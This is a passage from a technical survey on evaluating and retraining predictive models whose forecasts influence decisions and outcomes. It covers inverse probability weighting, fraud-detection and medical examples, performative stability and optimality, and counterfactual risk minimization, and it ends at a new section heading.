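Boeken and colleagues likewise note that a correct forecast need not lead to a desirable outcome. The survival model correctly predicted what happens to patients who get radiotherapy, but the hospital used it to decide who should get radiotherapy, which also requires a forecast of survival without it. For slow-growing tumors, survival is 60% with or without radiotherapy. For fast-growing tumors, it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without, so the hospital should treat the patients with fast-growing tumors. Evaluating the two forecasts requires estimating outcomes under two policies, treating everyone and treating no one, each of which some patients in the records did not follow.

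### Weighting the cases that followed the policy

The procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator names the policy under which the forecasts should hold, such as no treatment.
2. For each case, the evaluator looks up or estimates the probability of the action that this policy prescribes, given everything that influenced the decision.
3. The evaluator keeps only the cases that followed the policy and weights each by the inverse of this probability.
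4. The evaluator computes the Brier loss, calibration and discrimination from the weighted cases.

If $x_i$ stands for the recorded features of case $i$ and $a$ for the action the policy prescribes, the estimated Brier loss over $n$ cases is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\frac{(f_i-y_i)^2}{\pi(a\mid x_i)}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of cases, including those that did not follow the policy. Unlike the weighted score, this estimate covers one policy at a time. To check calibration, the evaluator compares the forecasts in each group with the weighted frequency of the outcome. To compute the AUC, the evaluator weights each pair of patients by the product of their two weights.

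Suppose the first hospital's doctors treat only 80 of the 100 high-risk patients, chosen at random. Of the 20 left untreated, 8 have a heart attack. Each of the 20 had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each gets a weight of 5. The low-risk patients all go untreated, so each gets a weight of 1.

| Method | Average risk without treatment | Brier loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records, unweighted | 13% | 0.141 | 0.57 |
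| Untreated patients, unweighted | 15% | 0.115 | 0.66 |
| Untreated patients, weighted | 25% | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| Truth if nobody were treated | 25% | 0.165 | 0.70 |

Discarding the treated patients is not enough, because those who remain are mostly at low risk. The weights restore the original mix by counting 20 of them as 100.

### Fraud detection with known probabilities

A company that blocks suspicious payments never learns which of them were fraudulent. Manapat described a solution in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 talk about the payment company Stripe. The company randomly lets through some payments that the model would block and waits to see whether they are fraudulent. Because the company sets the probabilities of letting payments through, it doesn't have to estimate them.

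Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and the model would flag about 1,000 legitimate payments. Suppose it also flags 700 of the frauds. Its *precision*, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 700/1,700, or 41%. Its *recall*, the share of frauds that it flags, is 70%. If the company blocks all 1,700 flagged payments, it cannot compute either number.

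Now suppose it lets through one flagged payment in ten. On average, it sees the following:

| | Payments | Let through | Frauds among these | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,700 | 170 | 70 | 10 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 998,300 | 998,300 | 300 | 1 | 300 |

The weighted figures give the correct precision and recall. Without weights, the recall would appear to be 70/370, or 19%, because the company blocked most of the frauds that the model found. The random draw gives the weighted recall a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

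The company can use the same payments to test a model it has never deployed. Suppose a new model flags 1,000 of the payments that the old model flagged. The company let through 100 of these and found 60 frauds, so it estimates that the 1,000 include 60 × 10 = 600 frauds. The new model also flags 200 payments that the old model missed, 80 of them fraudulent. It would therefore catch an estimated 600 + 80 = 680 frauds. Its recall is 68%, slightly below the old model's, but its precision is higher, at 680/1,200, or 57%, and it would block far fewer honest customers.

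Without weights, the new model's recall would appear to be 140/370, or 38%, twice that of the old one. Unweighted records favor any model that disagrees with the deployed one, because nearly all the frauds that the deployed model missed are visible and most of those it caught are hidden. Manapat notes that weighting lets the company compare any number of models and policies without running each one on live payments.

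Letting frauds through costs money, so Manapat recommends spending this "reversal budget" where it matters most. Suppose 1,200 of the flagged payments have borderline scores and include 300 frauds, while the other 500 have high scores and include 400. If the company lets through 10% of the borderline payments and 2% of the high-scoring ones, it admits about 38 frauds, compared with about 70 if it lets through 10% of both groups. The borderline payments it lets through then get a weight of 10, and the high-scoring ones a weight of 50.

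The standard error of the recall rises to about 4.5 points. But the estimate of the 300 frauds among borderline payments is as precise as before, and the company needs only that estimate to decide whether to stop blocking those payments.

Manapat also warns that payments by the same person are not independent. If a fraudster tries a stolen card five times and each attempt has a separate 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. The company would do better to make one random draw for the whole session and apply it to all five attempts. In 2018, Senthil Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* still listed this kind of evaluation among three major problems in building Stripe's fraud detection, along with labeling fraud consistently and coping with its rarity.

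### Medical records with estimated probabilities

Doctors do not usually choose treatments by lot, so the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities, typically with a regression that predicts treatment from the patient's recorded features. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, list three conditions for the weighted estimate to be right:

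- *consistency*: a patient whose treatment matches the policy has the outcome that the policy would have produced;
- *exchangeability*: among patients with the same recorded features, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared under the policy;
- *positivity*, or full support: every kind of patient has some chance of following the policy.

The regression that predicts treatment must also be adequate, but the model being evaluated need not be, and the two can use different features. For example, a hospital may need 50 variables to explain its doctors' past decisions, even if its risk model uses only age and blood pressure.

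In a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, scoring two models on unweighted records ranked them in the wrong order. About half of the patients received a treatment that lowered a continuous outcome by 3, and the goal was to predict the outcome without treatment. One model ignored treatment, while the other was trained on untreated patients with weights. On the unweighted records, the first model had a mean squared error of 2.9 and the second 5.5. The weighted estimates were 3.6 and 1.0, equal to the true errors without treatment. The second model looked worse on the unweighted records only because its predictions were 3 too high for the treated half, which added 9 × ½ = 4.5 to its error.

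Weighting can also make the estimate worse. In a second simulation, with a yes-or-no outcome, the true Brier loss without treatment was 0.211, and the unweighted estimate was 0.207. Weights from a correct treatment regression gave 0.212. When the regression omitted the squared terms that influenced treatment, the weighted estimate was 0.221, further off than the unweighted one. A doubly robust estimate, which combines the weights with predictions of the loss, was right with either regression.

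Boyer and colleagues then applied the method to cardiovascular risk in 4,149 Americans with no history of heart disease or statin use. Statins lower cholesterol, and a guideline recommends them to people whose ten-year risk without them exceeds 7.5%. But some participants began taking statins during the study, so an ordinary model trained on the records tends to understate the risk without statins. They compared such a model with one trained on weighted data from people who had not started statins, and estimated both models' Brier losses in four ways.

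| Estimate of the Brier loss without statins | Ordinary model | Model trained with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted records | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Predicted losses alone | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weights alone | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 |

The unadjusted records favor the ordinary model, and the other three estimates favor the weighted one. These differences are at most about one standard error, so they don't settle which model is better. The weighted model was also better calibrated for people without statins. (The article's text describes discrimination as worse in the statin-free population, but its table gives higher AUCs there.)

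### Treatments that start later

A further difficulty with statins is that patients can start treatment at any time. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, handle this by following each patient only until that patient departs from the policy, and weighting each remaining patient by the inverse of the probability of having kept to the policy so far. If a patient's chances of staying untreated at three visits were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability is their product, 0.36, and the weight is about 2.8. The evaluator has to estimate these chances from the records used for the evaluation, since doctors elsewhere may have treated patients differently.

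Keeping only the patients who never started treatment introduces its own bias. A patient who dies untreated in the first year cannot start treatment in the second, so patients who die early stay in the untreated group while many survivors leave it.

Keogh and van Geloven measured this bias in 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 patients each, of whom about half started treatment at some point. For an accurate model of untreated risk, the ratio of observed to predicted events should have been 1.00. It was 1.15 among patients who never started treatment, and 1.00 with weighting. The AUC was 0.63 among the never-treated, while the true value and the weighted estimate were both 0.57. When the model overstated the risk, the true ratio was 0.86, but the ratio among the never-treated was 0.97 because the bias nearly canceled the model's error, making the model look well calibrated.

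The application to real data covers 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. One model predicted each person's risk without a transplant, and another predicted it with a transplant. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, and the weighted ratios of observed to predicted events were 0.98 and 1.06, respectively. The AUC was 0.78 for the first model but only 0.55 for the second, whose predictions barely separated people who would do well after a transplant from those who would not.

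Their *scaled Brier scores* are doubtful. This score is the share by which a model reduces the Brier loss compared with giving everyone the average risk. If higher forecasts go with higher true risks, it cannot exceed twice the AUC minus one. That limit is 56% for the model without a transplant and 10% for the other model, but they report 66.8% and 12.0%. Large or badly scaled weights could produce this mismatch, because they affect the AUC and the scaled Brier score differently. In their evaluation of the first model only on people who never had a transplant, the AUC was the same but the scaled Brier score was 18.2%.

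Few studies report this kind of evaluation. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that predicted outcomes under a stated treatment policy. None of the 13 studies assessed how well the predictions performed.

### Checks on the weights

Some failures leave traces in the weights. Three simple checks find many of them:

- The weights should add up to roughly the number of cases in the full records, because the weighted cases stand for everyone.
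- The weighted cases should have the same mix of features as the full records, including the share of high-risk patients, average age and so on.
- The *effective sample size*, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, shows roughly how many equally weighted cases would give the same precision.

The next table shows the checks for the first hospital, which has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. The weights should add up to 200, and high-risk patients should make up half of the weighted total. The estimated risk is the weighted share of untreated patients who have a heart attack.

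| Situation | Sum of weights | Weighted share at high risk | Effective sample size | Estimated risk without treatment | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors leave 20 high-risk patients untreated by chance | 200 | 50% | 67 | 25% | 25% |
| Doctors treat every high-risk patient | 100 | 0% | 100 | 10% | 25% |
| Doctors leave 2 high-risk patients untreated by chance | 200 | 50% | 8 | 5%, 30% or 55% | 25% |
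| As in the first row, but the weights ignore risk | 200 | 17% | 120 | 15% | 25% |
| Doctors leave 20 high-risk patients untreated for an unrecorded reason | 200 | 50% | 67 | 25% | 33% |

In the second row, doctors treated every high-risk patient, so the weights add up to only half of what they should. A regression with many features can hide this problem by estimating a small positive probability of no treatment for patients whom doctors would always treat. The evaluator should therefore also count how many patients of each kind received the decision that the policy prescribes.

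If doctors treat every patient with a forecast above 20%, the records contain no untreated outcomes above that threshold. Two models that agree below 20% and disagree above it will then look equally good at predicting risk without treatment, and weighting cannot fix this. The evaluator can either report performance only for forecasts at which some patients went untreated, or change the policy. Keogh and van Geloven advise evaluators to consider only policies that enough patients followed, and suggest that defining a policy more loosely may help. For example, "starts treatment within six months" covers more patients than "starts treatment today".

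**Extreme weights.** In the third row, two patients with weights of 50 represent the whole high-risk group. The estimate is right on average, but each heart attack among the two moves it by 25 percentage points. The first two checks pass, and only the effective sample size of 8 reveals the problem.

The error may also appear in one measure and not in another. In one of Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, an average of only 31 patients out of 3,000 were still untreated after the last visit. The ratio of observed to predicted events was off by less than 0.01, but the AUC was too high by 0.05. An evaluator can cap the weights and accept some bias, because a finished model is no longer being fitted to the biased estimate. But a developer who uses capped estimates to pick the best of many models may still choose one whose score the bias happens to improve.

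The fourth row uses a wrong model of treatment, which gives every untreated patient the same weight, as if doctors had ignored risk. The weights add up correctly and the effective sample size looks excellent, but high-risk patients make up only a sixth of the weighted total. Comparing averages may not be enough to detect a wrong model. In the second simulation by Boyer and colleagues, an evaluator would also have to compare the spread of one feature, because treatment depended on its square.

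Disagreement between estimators is another warning sign. The three adjusted methods should agree on average if the treatment regression and the predictions of the loss are both right, but in the statin study their estimates for the ordinary model ranged from 0.086 to 0.109. Boyer and colleagues conclude that the regression, the predictions or both were probably wrong.

**Unrecorded reasons for treatment.** In the last row, the doctors leave high-risk patients untreated if they look robust, but do not record this reason. Of these 20 patients, 8 have a heart attack, as before. The 80 frailer patients would have had a 60% risk without treatment, instead of 40%. The true risk in the high-risk group is therefore 56%, so the model's forecast of 40% is too low. But the evaluator sees the same records as in the first row, so every check gives the same result and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

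No test on these records can detect the error, because the records do not include what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Without further assumptions, they show only that between 8 and 88 of the 100 high-risk patients would have had a heart attack if none had been treated. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. The evaluator can only argue from knowledge of how the doctors decide, or calculate how strong a hidden reason for treatment would have to be to change the conclusion.

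Adjusting for the recorded reasons usually still helps. Keogh and van Geloven simulated eight ways of violating their assumptions, including weights that left out a health marker on which doctors based treatment. The weighted estimates were closer to the truth than estimates from the never-treated or always-treated patients alone in 58 of 64 comparisons in one set of simulations, and in 52 of 64 in a second set where treatment and the marker had stronger effects. In the second set, omitting the marker lowered the ratio of observed to predicted events among untreated patients by 0.15, enough to make a good model appear to overestimate risk.

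Randomizing decisions removes the problem because the decisions then do not depend on unrecorded factors. A payment company can let a random sample of suspicious payments through, but a hospital cannot randomly withhold an effective treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead recommend randomizing which doctors see the model's forecasts, then comparing how the two groups' patients fare. Such a trial directly measures whether using the model helps patients, but it does not show whether the forecasts of untreated risk are correct.

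## Retraining a model on data its own deployment produced

Developers also use records of past decisions to train the next version of a model. The current version influenced those decisions, so the records show what happens when people act on its forecasts. Once a new version replaces it, the decisions change and the records go out of date. Developers usually respond by retraining on newer data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied when this cycle settles on one model and how good that model is.

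### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on case $z$, its *performative risk* is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. The model with the lowest performative risk is *performatively optimal*.

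Retraining solves a different problem. It takes the data that the current model $\theta$ produced and looks for the parameters $\theta'$ with the lowest loss on those data,

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta'),$$

which Perdomo and colleagues call the *decoupled performative risk*. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged, because no other parameters do better on the data it produced.

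"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to illustrate the difference between a model that retraining leaves unchanged and one that minimizes performative risk. Each toss has a feature $x$, which is either 1 or −1. The model's forecast for heads is $\frac12+\theta x$, and the true chance is $\frac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$, so raising the forecast raises the true chance by $\varepsilon$ times as much. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, converging to 0.25. At $\theta=0.25$, the forecast for $x=1$ and the true chance are both 0.75. But the performative risk under the Brier loss is $\frac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=1/3$. For $x=1$, this optimal model forecasts 0.833 when the true chance is only 0.767, yet its performative risk is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 at $\theta=0.25$.

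The optimal model exaggerates because a more extreme forecast makes the outcome easier to predict, as with the newspaper's AI in the bank example. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimal model typically more desirable than the stable one because its loss is lower. In the coin example, however, a principal who wants correct forecasts would prefer the stable model. Stability does not guarantee a good result. In the bank example, all three correct forecasts are stable, including the 90% forecast that makes a run likely.

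Retraining may also never converge. In the first Covid example, it would alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a change in the parameters shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the change. They measure the shift with the *earth mover's distance*, which multiplies the amount of probability that has to move by how far it moves.

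They also need a loss with enough curvature ($\gamma$) and with a slope that changes at a limited rate ($\beta$). Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the process converges if this factor is below 1. In the coin example, each round reduces the distance to a fifth of what it was. The curvature is essential because, with a loss that is linear in the parameter, retraining can jump between 1 and −1 however weak the model's influence is.

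Under similar conditions, the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the two can be far apart when the influence is strong. The performative risk need not be convex even when retraining converges, but the paper identifies conditions under which it is, so that a developer can minimize it step by step.

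A developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produced when deployed, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data that model would produce. Ratio weights can sometimes make it unnecessary to deploy the other models.

### Estimating the loss of an undeployed model

Suppose that forecast-invariance holds, so forecasts affect outcomes only through the action. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)$ be the chance that the principal takes action $a$ in a case with features $x$ after seeing the deployed model's forecast, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)$ the chance after seeing the new model's forecast. The new model's expected loss in such a case is

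$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)\sum_y p_a(y\mid x)\,\ell_{\text{new}}(a,y)\\
&=\;\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\sum_y p_a(y\mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}\;\ell_{\text{new}}(a,y).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line is an average over the old model's records. For each recorded case, the developer computes the new model's forecast and its loss on the recorded outcome, then multiplies this loss by the ratio of the two action probabilities. The weighted average estimates the performative risk; without the weights, it would estimate the decoupled risk. Each action counts as often as the new model would lead to it, whereas a weighted score counts each action once.

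Suppose the old model led to action 1 in 10% of cases and the new one would lead to it in 60%. Records of action 1 then get a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and records of action 0 get a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. With the success probabilities of the running example, 1,000 records would contain 25 successes in 100 cases of action 1 and 450 successes in 900 cases of action 0. The weighted number of successes is 25 × 6 + 450 × (0.4/0.9) = 350, so the new model would lead to success 35% of the time. Calculating the rate directly from the success probabilities gives the same result, 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35.

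The effective sample size is

$$\frac{1{,}000^2}{100\times 6^2+900\times 0.44^2}\;\approx\;265.$$

This is a good guide for the success rate. The estimate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, the same precision the developer would get by deploying the new model in about 263 cases. For the Brier loss of correct forecasts, the 1,000 records give only as much precision as about 111 such cases. Subtracting accurate predictions of the loss before weighting raises this number to about 172. If the old model had led to action 1 only 1% of the time, the effective sample size would be 28.

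### When the ratio is not available

The ratio's denominator is zero if the new model would lead to an action that the deployed model never led to. This is common because many organizations apply a fixed threshold to the forecast. Suppose a school gives extra help to exactly those students whose forecast chance of graduating is below 60%. A new model lowers one student's forecast from 65% to 55%, so the student would now get help. The school has no record of how students with an old forecast of 65% do with help, so the developer can estimate the new model's loss only for students whom both models treat alike.

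Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) note in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that, without full support, it is easy to construct cases where training on the records guarantees a worse choice than necessary, no matter how many records there are.

The ratio also fails if the forecast influences outcomes in a way that the records do not show. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways a bank's forecasts of default can influence whether borrowers default. A high forecast leads the bank to charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank can deal with this by forecasting the risk at each interest rate, since it records the rate. But applicants may also change their payment habits to get a better forecast, and these changes can break the link between payment habits and default that the model learned. The ratio corrects for how often each interest rate occurs, but not for changes in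 the risk of default at a given rate when applicants react to a different model.

Even when a forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken, the developer has to know how likely each action was under the old model, or estimate those probabilities from everything that influenced the decisions, as when working with medical records.

### Separate forecasts for each action need no weights

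Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining without inverse probability weights gives the correct conditional forecast if forecast-invariance holds, every action has a positive probability after every forecast, and the model is flexible enough to express the correct forecast.

This is because training fits each action's forecast separately. In the 1,000 records above, the forecast with the lowest Brier loss is 450/900 = 0.5 for action 0 and 25/100 = 0.25 for action 1. If another model had led to action 1 in 60% of cases, the records would contain 600 cases of action 1, with 150 successes among them, and the forecast would again be 0.25. The old model affects how many records each action has, but not their success rate. The next round of retraining therefore gives the same forecasts, apart from chance variation. With 100 records, the standard error of the forecast for action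 1 is 4.3 percentage points, and weights would not reduce it.

Boeken and colleagues describe the resulting model as both performatively stable and performatively optimal, and say that this resolves the problems Perdomo and colleagues raised. The optimality claim depends on a changed definition, because they measure performative risk by the divergence. If the risk is measured by the Brier loss instead, the correct model is still stable but may not be optimal. Under the threshold rule with the coin, a developer who searched for the model with the lowest Brier loss after deployment would choose one that forecasts 0.4 for both actions, which is the same false forecast that benefits a dishonest forecaster.

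Full support matters even though nobody is trying to steer. If the principal always takes the action with the higher forecast, and the first model's forecasts happen to be 0.2 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1, then all the records concern action 1 and retraining never corrects the forecast for action 0.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three authors, describes another stable model, which forecasts what would happen if no model were in use. In the hospital that predicts heart attacks, such a model would keep forecasting 40% for the high-risk group. Retraining the model toward the same target leaves it unchanged, but the model does not minimize the performative risk because treatment lowers the group's actual heart attack rate below the forecast.

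### One number for two actions

Weights matter when the model cannot express the correct forecast. Suppose it gives a single forecast for both actions, perhaps because the action is not among its inputs. Action 1 is cheaper, so the principal takes it with probability 5/6 if the forecast is at least 0.4, and with probability 1/6 otherwise.

If the first records come from a period when the principal took action 1 in one-sixth of cases, the overall success rate is 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.25 = 0.458, and the model forecasts this rate. The principal then takes action 1 in five-sixths of cases, and the success rate falls to 0.292. After retraining, the model forecasts 0.292, but the principal goes back to taking action 0 in five-sixths of cases and the success rate returns to 0.458, so the forecast is wrong after every round.

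The developer can stop the cycle by weighting the records to fixed shares, for example half for each action. First-period records with action 0 get a weight of 0.5/(5/6) = 0.6, and those with action 1 get a weight of 0.5/(1/6) = 3. The weighted success rate is 0.375, and it would be the same in records from any other period.

| Training | Forecast | Share of action 1 after deployment | Success rate after deployment | Brier loss after deployment |
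|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, first round | 0.458 | 5/6 | 0.292 | 0.234 |
| Unweighted, second round | 0.292 | 1/6 | 0.458 | 0.276 |
| Weighted to equal shares | 0.375 | 1/6 | 0.458 | 0.255 |
| Ratio weights, lowest performative risk | 0.400 | 5/6 | 0.292 | 0.218 |

The weighted forecast is stable, but it estimates how often the principal would succeed by choosing between the actions with a fair coin, not how often the principal succeeds with the mix of actions that follows the forecast. No single forecast could match that actual success rate, because any forecast of 0.4 or more leads to a success rate of 0.292 and any lower forecast leads to 0.458.

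In the last row, the developer uses ratio weights to estimate the loss of every possible forecast and picks the forecast with the lowest estimate. That forecast is 0.4, just high enough to make the principal choose the more predictable action. Ratio weights estimate the performative risk without bias, so minimizing the estimate favors low entropy, just as minimizing the performative risk does. A developer who wants accurate forecasts should use weights based on fixed shares or, better, train a separate forecast for each action.

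The same problem occurs in milder form in any model too simple to fit all cases. Such a model's forecasts are a compromise between groups of cases, determined by each group's share of the records. When the deployed model changes these shares, retraining changes the forecasts even if no outcome probability has changed.

### Choosing among many models with weighted records

Swaminathan and Joachims use an older system's records to train a new system that makes decisions, such as which advertisement or news article to show. Each record contains the situation, the decision, the loss that followed and the probability with which the old system made that decision. They use ratio weights to estimate the loss of any candidate system, then search for the candidate with the lowest estimate. They describe three ways a simple search goes wrong.

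The first problem is that a new system that would never make any of the recorded decisions gets zero weight on every record, so its estimated loss is zero. When losses are never negative, as with the Brier loss, zero is the best possible estimate. Subtracting a constant so that all losses lie between −1 and 0 fixes this, because zero is then the worst possible estimate.

The second problem is that a few large weights can dominate the estimate, so they cap the weights. The third is that some estimates are much noisier than others, so a search for the best-scoring system tends to pick one whose estimate is too good by luck.

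For example, suppose the old system chose a default action in 60% of 1,000 cases and each of 20 alternatives in 2%. The default succeeds half the time, and each alternative succeeds a quarter of the time. The estimated success rate for always choosing a given alternative is based on about 20 records, each with a weight of 50. About a third of the time, at least one alternative will by chance have a higher estimated success rate than the default.

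*Counterfactual risk minimization* therefore adds a penalty for noise. The developer minimizes

$$\hat R(h)\;+\;\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(h)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the estimated loss of system $h$ with capped weights, the square root is its standard error over $n$ records, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the example, a penalty of one standard error lowers the chance of picking a bad alternative from about a third to about 3%. The price is that the search also rejects some good systems because they differ too much from the old one. Swaminathan and Joachims report that their training algorithm based on this principle generalized substantially better than earlier methods in tests where the system had to assign several labels to each item.

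More randomness in the old system doesn't always help, because the developer needs records of low-loss decisions, and a system that tries many poor options produces few of them.

### Learning from each deployment

If the developer doesn't know the action probabilities, they can instead deploy several models and compare the results. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) show how to do this with fewer deployments. Their method uses no weights. After each deployment, the developer can use the resulting cases and outcomes to compute the loss of every other model on the same data.

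This is the decoupled risk, which can differ from the other model's performative risk only as far as the data would change. If $\varepsilon$ limits how fast the data change with the parameters, and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, then

$$\bigl|\,\mathrm{PR}(\theta')-\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')\,\bigr|\;\le\;L\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert .$$

Suppose a deployed model has a loss of 0.25, and a second model has a loss of 0.40 on the same data. If deploying the second model would change its loss by at most 0.10, its performative risk is at least 0.30, so the developer can discard it without deploying it. When forecasts don't influence outcomes, one deployment is enough to compare all models, apart from sampling error.

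The method compares whole distributions of data, so it works even if forecasts affect outcomes in unrecorded ways. But it needs a limit on how abruptly the data can change, and a principal who switches actions at a threshold may violate any such limit. Ratio weights, by contrast, need only the action probabilities on both sides of the threshold.

### The part of the gradient that steers

Another approach is to improve the model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the performative risk fastest. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, split the gradient that gives this direction into two parts. The first, which is the only part retraining uses, is the change in the loss when the parameters change but the data stay the same. The second is the change in the loss because the data respond to the new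 parameters.

In the running example, the second part of the gradient is the incentive to steer. Suppose the principal takes action 1 with probability $0.5+f_1-f_0$. With the correct forecasts, $f_0=0.5$ and $f_1=0.25$, this probability is 0.25 and the first part of the gradient is zero. The second part is not zero, because lowering $f_0$ or raising $f_1$ makes action 1 more likely, and action 1 has an expected Brier loss 0.0625 lower than action 0. A developer who follows the full gradient ends up with $f_0=0.453$ and $f_1=0.328$, where the two parts cancel. Both forecasts are then wrong, and the expected loss has fallen only from 0.234 to 0.230.

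Whether a model learns to steer depends on how the developer trains it. Fitting forecasts to records leaves out the second part, so the model has no tendency to steer. Training by trial and error to maximize the Brier score after deployment includes the second part. Dividing the score by the action probability removes it, so correct forecasts are optimal again.

The same correction applies to several *bandit learners*, programs that choose actions and get data only on the result of the chosen action. The learners can take turns revising a shared forecast, as experts do in a decision market, and each learner's reward is the amount by which its revision improves the weighted score.

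Hamaguchi and colleagues want to include the second part because some goals depend on it. For example, a seller who sets prices to maximize profit but ignores their effect on sales will raise them too far. Their method combines repeated deployment with a partial model of the response. The developer must know the type of distribution, such as a Poisson distribution for daily sales, but not how its parameters depend on the prices. To estimate that dependence, the developer deploys one version with each price slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered. The basic method needs $2n+1$ deployments per step for $n$ prices, so ten prices need 21. In their experiments, it converged faster and more consistently than earlier methods.

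### Uncertainty and drift

Repeated retraining also raises the question of how certain the final parameters are, because each round starts from an estimate that contains the sampling errors of earlier rounds. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a central limit theorem for this process and uses it to construct confidence regions for the stable model.

In the coin example, if each round adds a variance of about $\sigma^2$ and passes on a fraction $\varepsilon^2$ of the variance it inherits, the total variance approaches $\sigma^2/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the standard error is only 2% larger than for a single round. With $\varepsilon=0.9$, it would be 2.3 times as large. In practice the developer does not know $\varepsilon$ and has to estimate the response. The method, which uses no ratio weights, does this by deploying slightly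 altered versions of the model, for example with slightly different prices in different local markets, and fitting a model of how the data distribution changes.

The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) assume that a share $1-\alpha$ of the data responds to the model and a share $\alpha$ follows an outside trend. They study plain retraining, without weights or a model of the response. Outside data make retraining more likely to converge because they multiply the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ by $1-\alpha$. For example, the earlier guarantee fails when this factor is 1.2, but if 40% of the data do not respond to the model, the factor falls to 0.72 and the guarantee holds.

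But the stable model now moves with the trend. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most proportional to the initial error plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well when the trend drifts slowly and may work badly when it changes rapidly. Drift also causes problems for ratio weights, which correct for the mix of actions in old records but not for later changes in success rates.

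### Predicting the response before deployment

A developer who knows how people respond doesn't need weights or a trial deployment. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study yes-or-no predictions that change the chance of the outcome according to a known linear formula. They derive an unbiased estimate of the performative risk from data collected before deployment.

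One of their examples is a patient whose disease is more likely to progress after a pessimistic prediction, because of stress. Suppose such a prediction raises the chance of progression from $p$ to $0.8p+0.2$, and an optimistic one leaves it unchanged. Of 100 patients, a model predicts progression for 50, of whom 30 would progress anyway. It predicts remission for the other 50, of whom 10 progress. Before deployment, the model is wrong about 20 + 10 = 30 patients. After deployment, 34 of the first group progress on average, so the model is wrong about 16 + 10 = 26 patients on average.

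The model appears more accurate because its pessimistic predictions make patients sicker. Minimizing the performative risk increases this harm. A pessimistic prediction is wrong with probability $0.8(1-p)$ and an optimistic one with probability $p$, so the risk is lowest when the model predicts progression whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.44 instead of 0.5. Patients with $p$ between these values get a harmful prediction because it is likely to come true.

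Kirev and colleagues prove that any class of models that can be learned from ordinary data can still be learned when there is a known response of this kind. They extend the result to responses that are only approximately known, but show that learning is impossible if the response can be arbitrary.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, assume only that the response is continuous, a weaker assumption that gives weaker guarantees. They bound how much worse a model can do in the whole population than in its training sample. The worst case occurs when people in the sample fulfill the forecasts but the wider population defies them, because the model then looks accurate until everyone uses it.

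They apply their bounds to German unemployment records. A job center in one region might assign training courses to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, then retrain the model on the results before the whole country adopts it. The more people it assigns to courses, the looser the bound, because the center is changing the population whose risks it is trying to learn. The bounds account for retraining on a sample that has already reacted to the model's deployment, but they don't use action probabilities. A job center that assigned some courses by lottery would know these probabilities, and could use inverse probability weights to estimate people's risk without a course.

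## Scoring methods that need no random decisions

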